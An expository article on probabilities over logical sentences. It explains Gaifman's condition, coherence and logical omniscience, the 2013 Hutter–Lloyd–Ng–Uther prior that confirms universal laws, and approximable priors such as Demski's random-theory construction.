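# Gaifman's condition and probabilities on logical sentences as a basis for logical priors

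## Probabilities on sentences and Gaifman's condition

A logical prior assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language before any evidence or proof is available. A reasoner can then update these probabilities by conditioning on what it learns, as a statistician does with hypotheses. In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski defines such a prior over theories in first-order logic, modeled on the priors used in algorithmic probability, and hopes it will help in the study of realistic reasoning.

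Some of the sentences are about the world, and ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about them well enough. Others are mathematical. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but does not know what the program outputs. The reasoner lacks no information about the world, but is uncertain about what follows from beliefs they already hold. This is called logical uncertainty. One might hope that a single assignment of probabilities could handle both kinds of uncertainty.

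In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman studied such assignments and tied the probability of a "for all x" sentence to the probabilities of its instances. His condition suits generalisations about the world fairly well, but in arithmetic it leaves no sentence uncertain.

### Sentences, theories and models

First-order logic has variables, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), and symbols for particular objects, functions and properties. A sentence is a formula in which a quantifier governs every variable, such as "for all x, x + 0 = x". The formula "x + 0 = 5" is not a sentence, because its truth depends on what x is. A theory is a set of sentences taken as axioms. A model of a theory is a domain of objects, together with an interpretation of the symbols, in which all the axioms are true. The natural numbers are a model of the one-axiom theory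 "for every x there is a y greater than x", but the set {0, 1, 2} is not, because it contains nothing greater than 2.

Peano arithmetic is the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, the successor function S (which takes each number to the next), addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every formula: if 0 has the property it expresses, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Numerals are the language's names for numbers. The numeral for 3 is S(S(S(0))), usually abbreviated to 3.

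The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of these axioms, but Peano arithmetic also has nonstandard models. We can construct one by adding a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite set of these new axioms is true of the ordinary numbers if c stands for a large enough one. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does, so the old and new axioms together have a model. That model contains an element larger than every number named by a numeral.

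This section uses two forms of arithmetic sentence. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all n, R(n)", where a computation can check R(n) for each n. For example, "no number n codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic" expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m with R(n, m)", such as "for every n there is a prime m larger than n", which Euclid proved. The consistency sentence is true, but Gödel showed that it has no proof in Peano arithmetic, so it is false in some nonstandard models. In those models, some element satisfies the formula for "n codes a proof of 0 = 1", but that element is larger than every number named by a numeral and doesn't correspond to a proof anyone could write down.

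### Coherence and logical omniscience

What should a probability on sentences satisfy? Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, need just two rules for a function P that gives each sentence a non-negative number:

1. If φ is valid (true in every interpretation), then P(φ) = 1.
2. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

These rules imply the familiar laws of probability. Since φ and not-φ are incompatible and "φ or not-φ" is valid, P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ). If ψ follows from φ, then φ and not-ψ are incompatible, so P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ) ≤ 1, and hence P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). Equivalent sentences therefore have the same probability. The assignment is coherent relative to a background theory, such as Peano arithmetic, when it obeys these rules with the theory's axioms assumed, so that every theorem has probability 1.

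The probabilities of two sentences do not in general determine the probability of their conjunction. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) gives an example in which φ and not-φ each have probability 1/2. The conjunction "φ and φ" then has probability 1/2, but "φ and not-φ" has probability 0. Specifying a prior therefore requires assigning probabilities to compound sentences too.

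The usual defence of the rules is a betting argument that goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti. Someone who prices a ticket on φ at 0.6 and a ticket on not-φ at 0.6 will pay 1.2 for a pair that returns exactly 1. Fenstad (1964), in *Algebraic Logic and the Foundation of Probability*, extended this argument to gambles on infinitely many events at once. He proved that betting rates avoid certain loss exactly when they form a countably additive probability measure, meaning that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities.

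Fenstad also proved a version of the following theorem. For a countable language, an assignment P is coherent relative to a theory T if and only if there is a probability measure over the models of T such that P(φ) is the measure of the set of models in which φ is true. In effect, a coherent reasoner draws a model at random. Any such measure gives a coherent assignment because measures are additive. For the converse, we give the set of models of φ the weight P(φ). Incompatible sentences have disjoint sets of models, so the weights add. To show that the weights are countably additive, suppose the model sets of φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on each contain the next, and no model lies in all of them. If each φn had a model, compactness would give a model of all of them together. So some φn has no models, and the weights reach 0 at that point. Carathéodory's extension theorem then gives the full measure.

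The theorem also implies that a coherent reasoner is logically omniscient. Every theorem of T is true in every model of T, so the reasoner is certain of all of them from the outset, however long the shortest proof. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 10^100th digit of π. A sensible person who has not computed the digit gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. A coherent assignment relative to Peano arithmetic gives one of them probability 1 and the rest 0, because a (hopelessly long) calculation would determine the digit. The betting argument does not help the sensible person, since a bookmaker who had done the calculation could take their money.

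A coherent reasoner can still be unsure of sentences that are true in some models of Peano arithmetic and false in others, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic. As Yuan points out, a reasoner who comes to accept that sentence can condition on it in the ordinary way and rule out the models where it is false. But coherence cannot represent a reasoner changing its mind because it thought longer and found a proof.

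### The condition

Hosni and Landes trace both logic and probability, as mathematical subjects, to De Morgan and Boole in the middle of the nineteenth century. Rudolf Carnap later set out to define probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) report that his language had only a countable list of names, finitely many one-place predicates and no quantifiers. Without quantifiers, it could not express a universal law. Carnap also required his probabilities to be symmetric, which Gaifman and Snir regard as extremely restrictive.

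Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, worked instead with first-order languages and arbitrary probabilities. Jerzy Łoś, who had published on the axioms of probability in 1955, proposed a variant. Fenstad took part of his method from a lecture Łoś gave in Stockholm. He thought the proof in the lecture was incomplete, and he used compactness to derive a continuity property that Łoś had assumed. In 1966 Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work to languages with infinitely long formulas and gave the condition its name. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits Gaifman and then Scott and Krauss with adapting model theory to probability.

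For a language of arithmetic, the Gaifman condition is that for every formula B with one free variable,

P(for all x, B(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(B(0) and B(1) and … and B(n)).

Taking negations gives an equivalent form for the other quantifier:

P(there exists x with B(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(B(0) or B(1) or … or B(n)).

The limits always exist, because adding a conjunct never raises a probability and adding a disjunct never lowers it. In a language with other names, the instances range over all of them. Hutter and colleagues note that one name per object is enough. For example, 8, 3 + 5 and 2 × 4 are different terms for the same number, so only the instance for the numeral 8 is needed.

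Because "for all x, B(x)" implies each finite conjunction of its instances, coherence already requires its probability to be at most the limit of the conjunctions' probabilities. Gaifman's condition also requires the two to be equal.

### Exceptions without names

We can easily produce such a gap by adding to the language of arithmetic a new predicate B with no special axioms. We take a nonstandard model, pick an element c that no numeral names, and let B be true of everything except c. Let P(φ) be 1 if φ is true in this model and 0 otherwise. P is coherent because it is the measure that puts all its weight on this one model. Every B(n) is true, so every finite conjunction of them has probability 1 and the limit is 1. Yet "for all x, B(x)" is false and has probability 0. Induction does not rule this out, even if we extend the induction axioms to formulas containing B. The element just before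 c satisfies B and c does not, so the premise that B always passes from a number to the next is false.

A milder case puts half the probability on this model and half on a model where B has no exceptions. The universal sentence then starts with probability 1/2, and would stay there even if a reasoner verified B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on without end.

It is tempting to read the condition as countable additivity in logical dress, since both concern limits of longer and longer conjunctions. Hutter and colleagues are careful to separate them. Every coherent assignment on a countable language already comes from a countably additive measure over models; compactness saw to that. Countable additivity makes the limit in Gaifman's condition equal to the measure of the models in which all the named instances of B are true. The universal sentence has the measure of the models in which everything whatever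 has B. The difference between the two numbers is the weight on models whose only exceptions to B are unnamed, and the Gaifman condition is that this weight is zero for every formula B. (Hutter and colleagues put this in terms of "separating" interpretations, in which every false universal sentence has a named counterexample.)

Carnap noticed that the ordinary rules of proof similarly fail to fix the meaning of "for all". Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026) present his example in *Categoricity for an inferential $\omega$-logic and in $L_{\omega_1,\omega}$*. It uses two predicates F and G and a countable list of names, one of them b, and reads "for all x, F(x)" as "every named thing is F, and b is G". If every named thing is F but b is not G, the universal sentence is false although all its instances are true. The usual rules for "for all" are finitary and never lead from truth to falsehood under this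 reading, so they don't exclude it. The classical remedy is an ω-rule, which allows the inference from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2), … to "for all x, F(x)". Baldwin and Brîncuş prove that with their version of the rule, Peano arithmetic has only one model, up to renaming of its elements. Gaifman's condition is a probabilistic relative of the ω-rule. If every instance has probability 1, so does every finite conjunction of instances, and the condition then gives the universal sentence probability 1 too.

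One objection to Gaifman's condition is that many things have no name. A language with a name for every star in the catalogue may still lack a name for the one star that breaks a supposed law, and a reasoner who obeyed the condition would ignore that possibility. One can answer this by enlarging the language until every element of the domain has a name. In the example above, adding a name for c turns "not B(c)" into a named counterexample and closes the gap. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, a 2026 paper on computable inductive logics, proves that every probability satisfies the condition if all the structures under consideration have the same domain and the constants name every element of it. Gaifman's condition therefore looks more like an assumption about the domain than a principle of rational belief, an assumption that is reasonable for numbers but more of an idealisation for stars.

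The reply has greater drawbacks when the domain is uncountable. Gaifman and Snir handle this case by adding a name for every member of the domain and taking the supremum over finite disjunctions of instances. But they warn that the condition then no longer reduces to countable additivity, so some good measures fail it. Suppose a real number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let D(x) mean "x is the number drawn". For each named real r, D(r) has probability 0, and so does any finite disjunction of such sentences. The supremum is therefore 0, but "There is an x with D(x)" has probability 1. One can avoid the problem by using a predicate that means "the number drawn is less than v", where v is rational. Gaifman and Snir represent real-valued quantities this way in their main framework.

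### Fixed arithmetic and an uncertain world

That framework starts from a language for arithmetic, with numerals and symbols for addition and multiplication, and adds finitely many empirical predicates or function symbols. A world is an interpretation of the empirical symbols over the natural numbers, and arithmetic is the same in every world. Physical objects are represented by numbers, so H(v) might mean "toss v lands heads" or "the vth object in some list is red". H(13) is true in some worlds and false in others, but 2 + 2 = 4 in all of them. A probability on the language has to satisfy Gaifman's condition and the two rules above, with "valid" now meaning true in every world.

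Gaifman and Snir prove that if P satisfies Gaifman's condition, its values on sentences without quantifiers determine its values on all other sentences. They move all quantifiers to the front of a sentence and use induction on the number of times the quantifiers alternate between "for all" and "there exists". The probability of "there exists v with φ(v)" is the limit of the probabilities of the finite disjunctions φ(0) ∨ … ∨ φ(n) as n grows. Each disjunction is equivalent to a sentence one level down, whose probability is already known. The same argument works for "for all", with conjunctions instead of disjunctions.

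Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, where 0 < p < 1. Among quantifier-free sentences, one describing a particular pattern with k heads and j tails has probability p^k(1 − p)^j. The probability of at least one head in the first n tosses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which tends to 1, so "some toss lands heads" has probability 1. The sentence "for every u there is a v > u such that toss v lands heads" means that heads come up infinitely often. For each fixed u, the same calculation gives probability 1. Finite conjunctions of these sentences also have probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the whole sentence. More generally, if the only empirical symbols are predicates, any values on the quantifier-free sentences that obey the first two rules extend to exactly one probability on the full language.

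Gaifman and Snir prove that if a reasoner observes the truth or falsity of every atomic empirical sentence, one after another, then with probability 1 the conditional probability of any hypothesis in the language tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Two reasoners whose priors give probability 0 to the same events will also, with probability 1, come to agree. Gaifman and Snir call these "inner" answers. The probability in "with probability 1" is the reasoner's own prior, and the theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. A true hypothesis with prior probability 0 stays at 0, which is why they call a prior that gives 0 to consistent sentences dogmatic.

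### Every arithmetic truth gets probability 1

Gaifman and Snir's definition makes the reasoner certain of every true arithmetic sentence, because such a sentence is true in all their worlds. Gaifman's condition would imply the same certainty without this definition, assuming only that the reasoner gets individual calculations right.

Let P be coherent relative to Peano arithmetic and satisfy Gaifman's condition. Then P assigns probability 1 to every sentence of pure arithmetic (one with no empirical symbols) that is true of the ordinary natural numbers, and probability 0 to every such sentence that is false. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers, after moving them to the front of the sentence.

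- **No quantifiers.** The sentence is a numerical fact such as 2 + 3 = 5, or a combination of such facts by "and", "or" and "not". A finite calculation decides it, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce the calculation. Coherence then gives 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the false ones.
- **"For all x, B(x)", when true.** Each instance B(n) is true and has one quantifier fewer, so P(B(n)) = 1 by the induction hypothesis. A conjunction of finitely many sentences of probability 1 also has probability 1, because its chance of failing is at most 0 + 0 + … + 0. The limit is therefore 1, and by Gaifman's condition so is the probability of the universal sentence.
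- **"For all x, B(x)", when false.** Some instance B(m) is false and has probability 0 by the induction hypothesis. The universal sentence implies B(m), so its probability is 0 too.
- **"There exists x with B(x)".** This is the negation of "for all x, not B(x)", and the two previous cases cover it.

The argument uses Gaifman's condition only for true universal sentences and, with them, false existential ones; the other cases follow from coherence. This use of the condition removes the uncertainty that coherence leaves. For example, the sentence expressing the consistency of Peano arithmetic has no proof in the theory, and coherence alone allows it any probability between 0 and 1. But a calculation can verify each of its instances, "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", so under Gaifman's condition the sentence must have probability 1. Repeating this reasoning at each further quantifier covers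 true Π2 sentences and true sentences at all higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

Among the sentences of arithmetic, a function of this kind assigns value 1 to exactly the true ones. Gaifman and Snir observe that no formula of arithmetic can define such a function, since it would yield a definition of arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible. They therefore compare the complexity of priors using only the values on quantifier-free empirical sentences, which are easy to compute for an ordinary coin.

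So a prior that satisfies the condition may assign probability 1/2 to heads on the thirteenth toss, or 1/3 to the hypothesis that every toss lands heads. But there is only one probability it can assign to a given output of a program whose code the reasoner knows, or to the claim that a given program ever halts.

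## The 2013 prior of Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther

Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to "the coin lands heads" and nearly 1 to "all electrons have the same charge", and we want to assign probabilities to all other sentences. In a paper published in the *Journal of Applied Logic* in December 2013, Hutter and colleagues listed six properties the assignment should have. It should agree with the probabilities supplied, come with a consistent procedure for inference, and reduce to ordinary deduction when all the probabilities are 0 or 1. It should also allow Bayesian updating, learn in the limit, and be able to confirm universal hypotheses such as "all ravens are black".

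The last wish, that evidence can confirm universal hypotheses, is the hard one. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues write in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* that failure to do this "has plagued most if not all systems so far". Their remedy is a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives positive probability to every law one might need to learn.

### Names and possibilities

The paper uses higher-order logic, in which variables can range over properties and functions as well as objects. Induction can then be stated as a single axiom about every property, whereas first-order Peano arithmetic needs an axiom for each formula. Under Henkin semantics, "every property" means every property in a collection that the interpretation supplies, which may omit some properties. The compactness theorem holds under this reading but fails if the variables range over all properties. Hutter and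 colleagues remark that most of their development works in any logic with compactness, so the examples below use first-order sentences.

An interpretation is separating if, whenever two closed terms (names built from the language's symbols) stand for different functions, those functions differ at some argument that has a name. A property is a function that returns "true" or "false". If "for all x, B(x)" is false, B differs from the property that is true of everything, so in a separating interpretation some named object lacks B. Since a countable language has only countably many formulas, Gaifman's condition amounts to giving the non-separating interpretations a total probability of 0.

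Hutter and colleagues leave out the description operator, which many versions of higher-order logic use to form names such as "the x that is not B". If B fails only at one nonstandard number, this name refers to that number. The instances of a law would then have to include the new name, and checking B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on would no longer be enough. Hutter and colleagues know of no way to keep the operator and avoid this problem.

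They take their other requirement from Antoine Augustin Cournot, who wrote on probability in 1843. By Cournot's principle, an event of probability 0 that someone singles out in advance will not happen. So anyone who thinks an event possible should give it a positive probability. Bayesian updating adds a practical reason, since no evidence can raise a probability of 0. The paper has two versions of the requirement:

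- The strong Cournot condition gives positive probability to every satisfiable sentence, meaning every sentence with a model.
- The Cournot condition gives positive probability to every sentence with a separating model.

### Why the strong condition fails

The strong Cournot condition can conflict with Gaifman's condition, although it looks like the natural one. Hutter and colleagues show this in a language with one name, a, and one predicate, p. The sentence "a is p, and something is not p" has a model with two objects, one of them nameless, so the strong Cournot condition requires it to have positive probability. The sentence is equivalent to "there is an x such that x is not p and a is p". Its only named instance, "a is not p and a is p", is a contradiction, so Gaifman's condition requires the sentence to have probability 0.

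Adding a spare name b would fix this case, because b could name the second object. Hutter and colleagues prove that any satisfiable set of sentences has a separating model in some larger language. In arithmetic, though, this fix has a serious drawback. Let A be the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, which has finitely many axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, and no induction. Let E be the sentence "some n codes a proof of 0 = 1 from A". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem holds even for a theory this weak, so A does not refute E. "A and E" therefore has a model, and the strong Cournot condition gives this sentence positive probability.

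Gaifman's condition makes that probability the limit of the probabilities of finite disjunctions, whose disjuncts have the form "A, and n codes a proof of 0 = 1" for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since A is consistent, no ordinary number codes such a proof, and A is strong enough to prove this for each n separately. Every disjunct is therefore a contradiction, so the limit is 0. One could add a name for the nonstandard "proof", but then every law about numbers would have an extra instance, for a number that can't be reached by counting up from 0.

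Giving "A and E" probability 0 is not a mistake about arithmetic, since E is false of the ordinary numbers. But a reasoner who rules out sentences only by finding proofs would never rule this one out, because no proof refutes it. Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition and settle for the weaker Cournot condition.

### What it takes to confirm a law

A prior confirms a law if the law's probability tends to 1 as the reasoner verifies its named instances one after another. Write L for "for all x, φ(x)" and Cₙ for the conjunction of its first n instances. Since L implies Cₙ,

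P(L given Cₙ) = P(L) / P(Cₙ).

As n grows, P(Cₙ) falls towards a limit c that is at least P(L). If P(L) is positive, the ratio tends to P(L)/c, which equals 1 exactly when c = P(L). If P(L) is 0, the ratio never rises above 0. So a prior confirms L exactly when L has positive probability and Gaifman's equation holds for L.

Theorem 27 of the paper extends this to all laws. A prior confirms every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if it satisfies both Gaifman's condition and the Cournot condition. The two conditions suffice by the last paragraph. For the converse, suppose that P confirms every such hypothesis. Any sentence ψ is equivalent to the universal sentence "for all x, ψ and x = x". If ψ has a separating model, P confirms that universal sentence, so P(ψ) is positive, as the Cournot condition requires.

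We already have Gaifman's equation for laws with a separating model. If L has none, we pick any separating interpretation. L is false there, so it has a counterexample with a name t. Let χ be the sentence "not φ(t)". The weaker law "for all x, φ(x) or χ" is true in this interpretation, so Gaifman's equation holds for it. L and χ are incompatible, so the weaker law has probability P(L) + P(χ). Once t is among the first n names, Cₙ and χ are also incompatible, so the conjunction of the weaker law's first n instances has probability P(Cₙ) + P(χ). By Gaifman's equation, this tends to P(L) + P(χ), so P(Cₙ) tends to P(L).

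This converse makes Gaifman's condition hard to give up, because a reasoner must satisfy it to be able to learn every law that has a separating model. Such a reasoner must therefore accept the certainty about arithmetic that the condition implies.

### Three priors for one predicate

Let B(n) mean "raven n is black", with a raven for every natural number. Consider first a prior that puts weight 0.5 on the law that all ravens are black and 0.5 on a fair coin, which settles each raven's colour independently. Ten black ravens in a row have probability 1 under the law and 1/1024 under the coin. After seeing them, the reasoner gives the law probability

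0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/1024) = 1024/1025.

This prior satisfies Gaifman's condition and confirms "all ravens are black". But it violates the Cournot condition, because it gives probability 0 to "exactly the even-numbered ravens are black". After the reasoner sees one white raven, only the coin-flip part of the prior remains, so they never learn any other pattern.

Giving the law extra prior weight is an old remedy. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Rathmanner and Hutter, applies it to a reasoner who starts with a uniform distribution over the unknown proportion of black ravens. That distribution gives probability 0 to a proportion of exactly 1, so they add a point mass there. If the point mass and the uniform distribution each have weight 0.5, observing ten black ravens raises the law's probability only to 11/12, because high proportions below 1 make the evidence much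 more likely than a fair coin does. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that it is hard to say which other proportions deserve a point mass. They favour a universal prior that gives positive weight to every computable proportion.

If the coin gets all the weight, the law has probability 0, because it implies for every m that the first m ravens are black, which has probability 1/2^m. The law's probability stays at 0 however many black ravens turn up, and the next raven is still black with probability 1/2. The reasoner is certain from the start that a non-black raven exists. Hutter and colleagues point out that one can arrive at this prior by accident, by spreading probability evenly over sentences about individual ravens and adding the quantified sentences later. They conclude that one should include quantified sentences when constructing a prior, even if one only wants predictions about the next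 raven.

The remaining prior breaks Gaifman's condition. It puts 0.4 on the law, 0.4 on the coin, and 0.2 on a nonstandard model in which every raven with a numeral is black but one raven without a numeral is not. After n black ravens, the probability of the law is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4/2^n).

This tends to 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. As more black ravens are observed, the probability of the coin hypothesis tends to zero, but the law and the hidden exception keep the same relative probability because both predict that every raven with a numeral is black. After ten black ravens, the law has probability 0.666, while the probability that the next raven is black is 3073/3074.

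So a reasoner can become almost certain of the next instance and remain in doubt about the law. The uniform distribution without a point mass is a more extreme example. After 98 black ravens, it gives the next one a 99/100 chance of being black, but the law still has probability 0. The law implies the next instance, so if the law's probability tends to 1, the next instance's must too, but these examples show that the converse fails. The prior with the hidden exception does no harm to someone who only ever bets on numbered ravens, but Gaifman's condition matters to someone who wants to believe the law itself.

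### Building the prior

We still need a prior that does for every law what the mixture of law and coin does for one. Theorem 40 of the paper constructs it for any countable language:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on.
2. For each i, choose a separating interpretation Iᵢ in which χᵢ is true.
3. Give Iᵢ the mass 1/(i(i+1)), so that the masses run 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. If the same interpretation comes up more than once, add its masses.
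4. Let P(φ) be the total mass of the chosen interpretations in which φ is true.

The masses add up to 1 because 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1), so everything after the initial 1 cancels. P is coherent because it comes from a measure on interpretations. It satisfies Gaifman's condition because all these interpretations are separating, and the Cournot condition because χᵢ has probability at least 1/(i(i+1)). By Theorem 27, P confirms every universal hypothesis that has a separating model.

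No program can carry out the first step of the proof. Let φ be any sentence of pure arithmetic, and let A again be the axioms of Robinson arithmetic. If φ is true, the ordinary numbers are a separating model of "A and φ". Conversely, every arithmetic sentence has its usual truth value in every separating model of A, by the same induction on quantifiers that established certainty about arithmetic. Hence "A and φ" has a separating model exactly when φ is true. A program that listed the sentences with separating models could therefore be used to list the truths of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

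The second step is no easier, because computing P requires knowing which sentences are true in each chosen interpretation. For an interpretation that satisfies A, this again means deciding every sentence of arithmetic.

### Trees of sentences

Hutter and colleagues also try to describe all such priors. Their Theorem 50 shows that P satisfies the Cournot condition exactly when it is a weighted average, with positive weights, of coherent assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, where Pᵢ gives probability 1 to χᵢ. If every Pᵢ satisfies Gaifman's condition, so does P. In the prior of Theorem 40, each Pᵢ gives probability 1 to a single interpretation.

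Theorem 52 uses a tree instead of interpretations. The tree is built from a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … of all sentences. The root splits into a branch where φ₁ is true and one where it is false, each of these splits on φ₂, and so on. Each node represents the conjunction of the choices leading to it. The root has weight 1, each node's weight is divided between its two children, and contradictory nodes have weight 0. The coherent probabilities are exactly those obtained from such weightings. The strong Cournot condition holds exactly when all satisfiable nodes have positive weight, and the Cournot condition holds exactly when all nodes with a separating model have positive weight.

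Hutter and colleagues give only a sufficient rule for Gaifman's condition. Wherever a law "for all x, φ(x)" is false on a branch, the next split is on an instance φ(t) that can fail there, and all the branch's weight goes to the side where φ(t) is false, so each false law gets a named counterexample. But the rule gives probability 0 to "the law fails, but not at t", which may well have a separating model, so the resulting probability violates the Cournot condition. They repair this by building a separate tree for each χᵢ, with χᵢ at the top and all the weight on its truth, and averaging the trees. They call a complete characterisation of Gaifman probabilities in terms of trees a "major open problem".

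The trees make the prior a little easier to calculate. With the masses 1/(i(i+1)), the trees after the first m have total weight 1/(m+1), so 99 trees are enough to find a sentence's probability to within 0.01. Each tree need only be deep enough to reach that sentence. But the calculation still requires deciding which nodes have separating models, and no algorithm can do that.

### Background knowledge and the order of the list

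The paper's original question was how to extend probabilities already given for a few sentences to the rest. Some probabilities cannot be extended coherently. For example, two incompatible sentences cannot have probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. In general, n sentences divide the possibilities into at most 2^n cells, one for each combination of true and false. A coherent extension exists exactly when one can give the cells non-negative weights that add up to 1 and match the given probabilities, with weight 0 on any contradictory cell. For the extension to satisfy Gaifman's condition, every cell without a separating model must also have weight 0.

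Usually many extensions exist. Hutter and colleagues choose the one with the least relative entropy from the prior P, a measure of how much information the new assignment Q adds. For the cells, it is the sum of Q(cell) × log(Q(cell)/P(cell)). Minimising it changes the weights of the cells as little as the supplied probabilities allow and leaves the conditional probabilities inside each cell alone:

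Q(φ) = the sum over cells of Q(cell) × P(φ given the cell).

Suppose the prior splits its weight evenly between the law about ravens and the coin, and background knowledge gives the law probability 0.2. The new assignment gives 0.2 to the law and 0.8 to the coin, and observing ten black ravens now raises the law's probability to 256/257. If all the supplied probabilities are 1, only one cell has nonzero weight, and the method reduces to ordinary conditioning. Every logical consequence of the background sentences then gets probability 1, as the wish list requires. If P satisfies Gaifman's condition, so does Q.

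The answers still depend on P, and the construction leaves much of P arbitrary. In the Monty Hall problem, where a prize is behind one of three doors, Hutter and colleagues have to require the prior to treat the doors alike. Otherwise, a tree that divides its weight evenly at each split would give "the prize is behind door 1" a probability of 1/2.

The order of the list in Theorem 40 matters even more. Suppose the list begins with "0 = 0". Every interpretation makes this true, so its mass of 1/2 can go to any separating interpretation, such as one in which only the first million ravens are black. Suppose also that "all ravens are black" comes thousandth and is true in no chosen interpretation except the one chosen for it. The law then starts with a probability of about one in a million. After a million black ravens, its probability has risen to at most two in a million, and the reasoner still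 gives a probability of at least 1/2 to the next raven not being black. One more black raven rules out the first interpretation, and the law's probability eventually approaches 1, as Theorem 27 guarantees. But Hutter and colleagues recommend these priors only "at least asymptotically", and their theorem sets no limit on how long this may take.

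## Priors that can be approximated: Demski, Christiano and the Sawin–Demski theorem

No program can calculate the 2013 prior, and researchers at MIRI wanted a prior that a machine could at least approximate. They asked for computable approximability, which means that some program takes a sentence φ and a stage t and outputs a number pₜ(φ), and for every φ these numbers converge to P(φ) as t grows. The program may keep revising its output, and the definition doesn't require any way to tell when the large revisions are over. For example, a program can approximate the truth value of "program q halts" by running q and outputting 0 until q halts and 1 from then on. The limit is correct whether or not q halts, but someone who has seen a million zeros can't tell whether a 1 will follow.

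### Why approximability, and why not more

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) list computability first among their requirements for reasoning about logic. They accept that such reasoning never ends, since more thinking can always turn up new logical facts. But they argue that a method cannot be practical if no program can carry it out. MIRI's practical aim was to develop the tools for building highly reliable artificial reasoners.

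On the philosophical side, Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that a norm does not bind real reasoners if no computable reasoner could satisfy it even in principle. Jennifer Carr, whose view he discusses, defends studying what computationally unlimited believers would believe. One could defend the 2013 prior in a similar way.

Lopez-Wild calls a number like π computable because a program can produce it to any accuracy we ask for. Approximability is weaker, because the program gives no bound on its error. No assignment P that is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic is computable. Suppose a program, given any sentence φ, always halts with a number within 1/4 of P(φ). Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence D that is true exactly when the program's output for D is below 1/2. If the output is below 1/2, Peano arithmetic can prove D by reproducing the calculation,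 so P(D) = 1 and the program is wrong by more than 1/2. If the output is 1/2 or more, Peano arithmetic refutes D in the same way, so P(D) = 0 and the program is wrong by at least 1/2.

So a coherent prior over arithmetic can at best be approximated. If Lopez-Wild's principle is correct, it also follows that coherence relative to Peano arithmetic is not a norm for real reasoners.

### Less dogmatic priors are harder to define

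Gaifman and Snir had already found a trade-off between open-mindedness and complexity in 1982. They measure a prior's complexity by its values on quantifier-free empirical sentences alone. A prior is definable if a formula of arithmetic defines these values, and its level depends on how many quantifier alternations the formula needs. Computable priors are at the first level, and priors whose quantifier-free values are approximable are at the second.

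For any computable prior over coin tosses, we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly by choosing heads whenever the prior gives heads a probability of at most 1/2, given the sequence so far, and tails otherwise. The first m tosses of this sequence then have probability at most 1/2^m, so the law "the tosses follow this sequence" has probability 0. A program can only estimate the prior's values, so Gaifman and Snir prove the result with 1/2 + 1/k in place of 1/2, for any whole number k. With k = 10, a reasoner with this prior who has watched the pattern hold for a million tosses still gives less than 0.6 to its holding on the next one. The pattern is computable, so a short program could express this law. Gaifman and Snir credit Hilary Putnam with the idea of using a diagonal argument.

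One can repair the prior by averaging it with another that gives the missed law probability 1. The average is still computable and is less dogmatic, but the same construction produces a new law that it misses. To cover all the priors at one level of complexity, Gaifman and Snir list them and average them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The result is a prior at a higher level of complexity that gives positive probability to every sentence that any prior on the list does.

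No prior at any level of the scale gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in one of Gaifman and Snir's worlds. Let T be the sentence "H is true of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetic sentences", which can be written as a finite list of conditions on H. T is true in one of those worlds. If a definable prior gave T positive probability, then conditional on T, the probability of H at the code number of an arithmetic sentence would be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. This would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which is impossible, so every definable prior gives T probability 0. The 2013 prior has to give T positive probability, even in conjunction with the axioms of Robinson arithmetic. That requirement would put it beyond every level of the scale even without its certainty about arithmetic.

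### Demski's random theories

Demski published an approximable prior in 2012. He first considers taking a universal prior over strings of bits and letting the nth bit stand for the truth or falsity of the nth sentence. But such a prior ignores the logical relations between the sentences, so a reasoner who accepts a sentence would still give some probability to its negation. Demski instead generates whole theories at random:

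1. Draw a sentence from a random grammar, which picks each connective, quantifier and symbol with a fixed probability.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, and discard it otherwise.
3. Repeat forever.

P(φ) is the probability that the process eventually keeps φ. The grammar gives every sentence φ a positive chance G(φ) of coming up on each draw, and longer sentences tend to have smaller chances.

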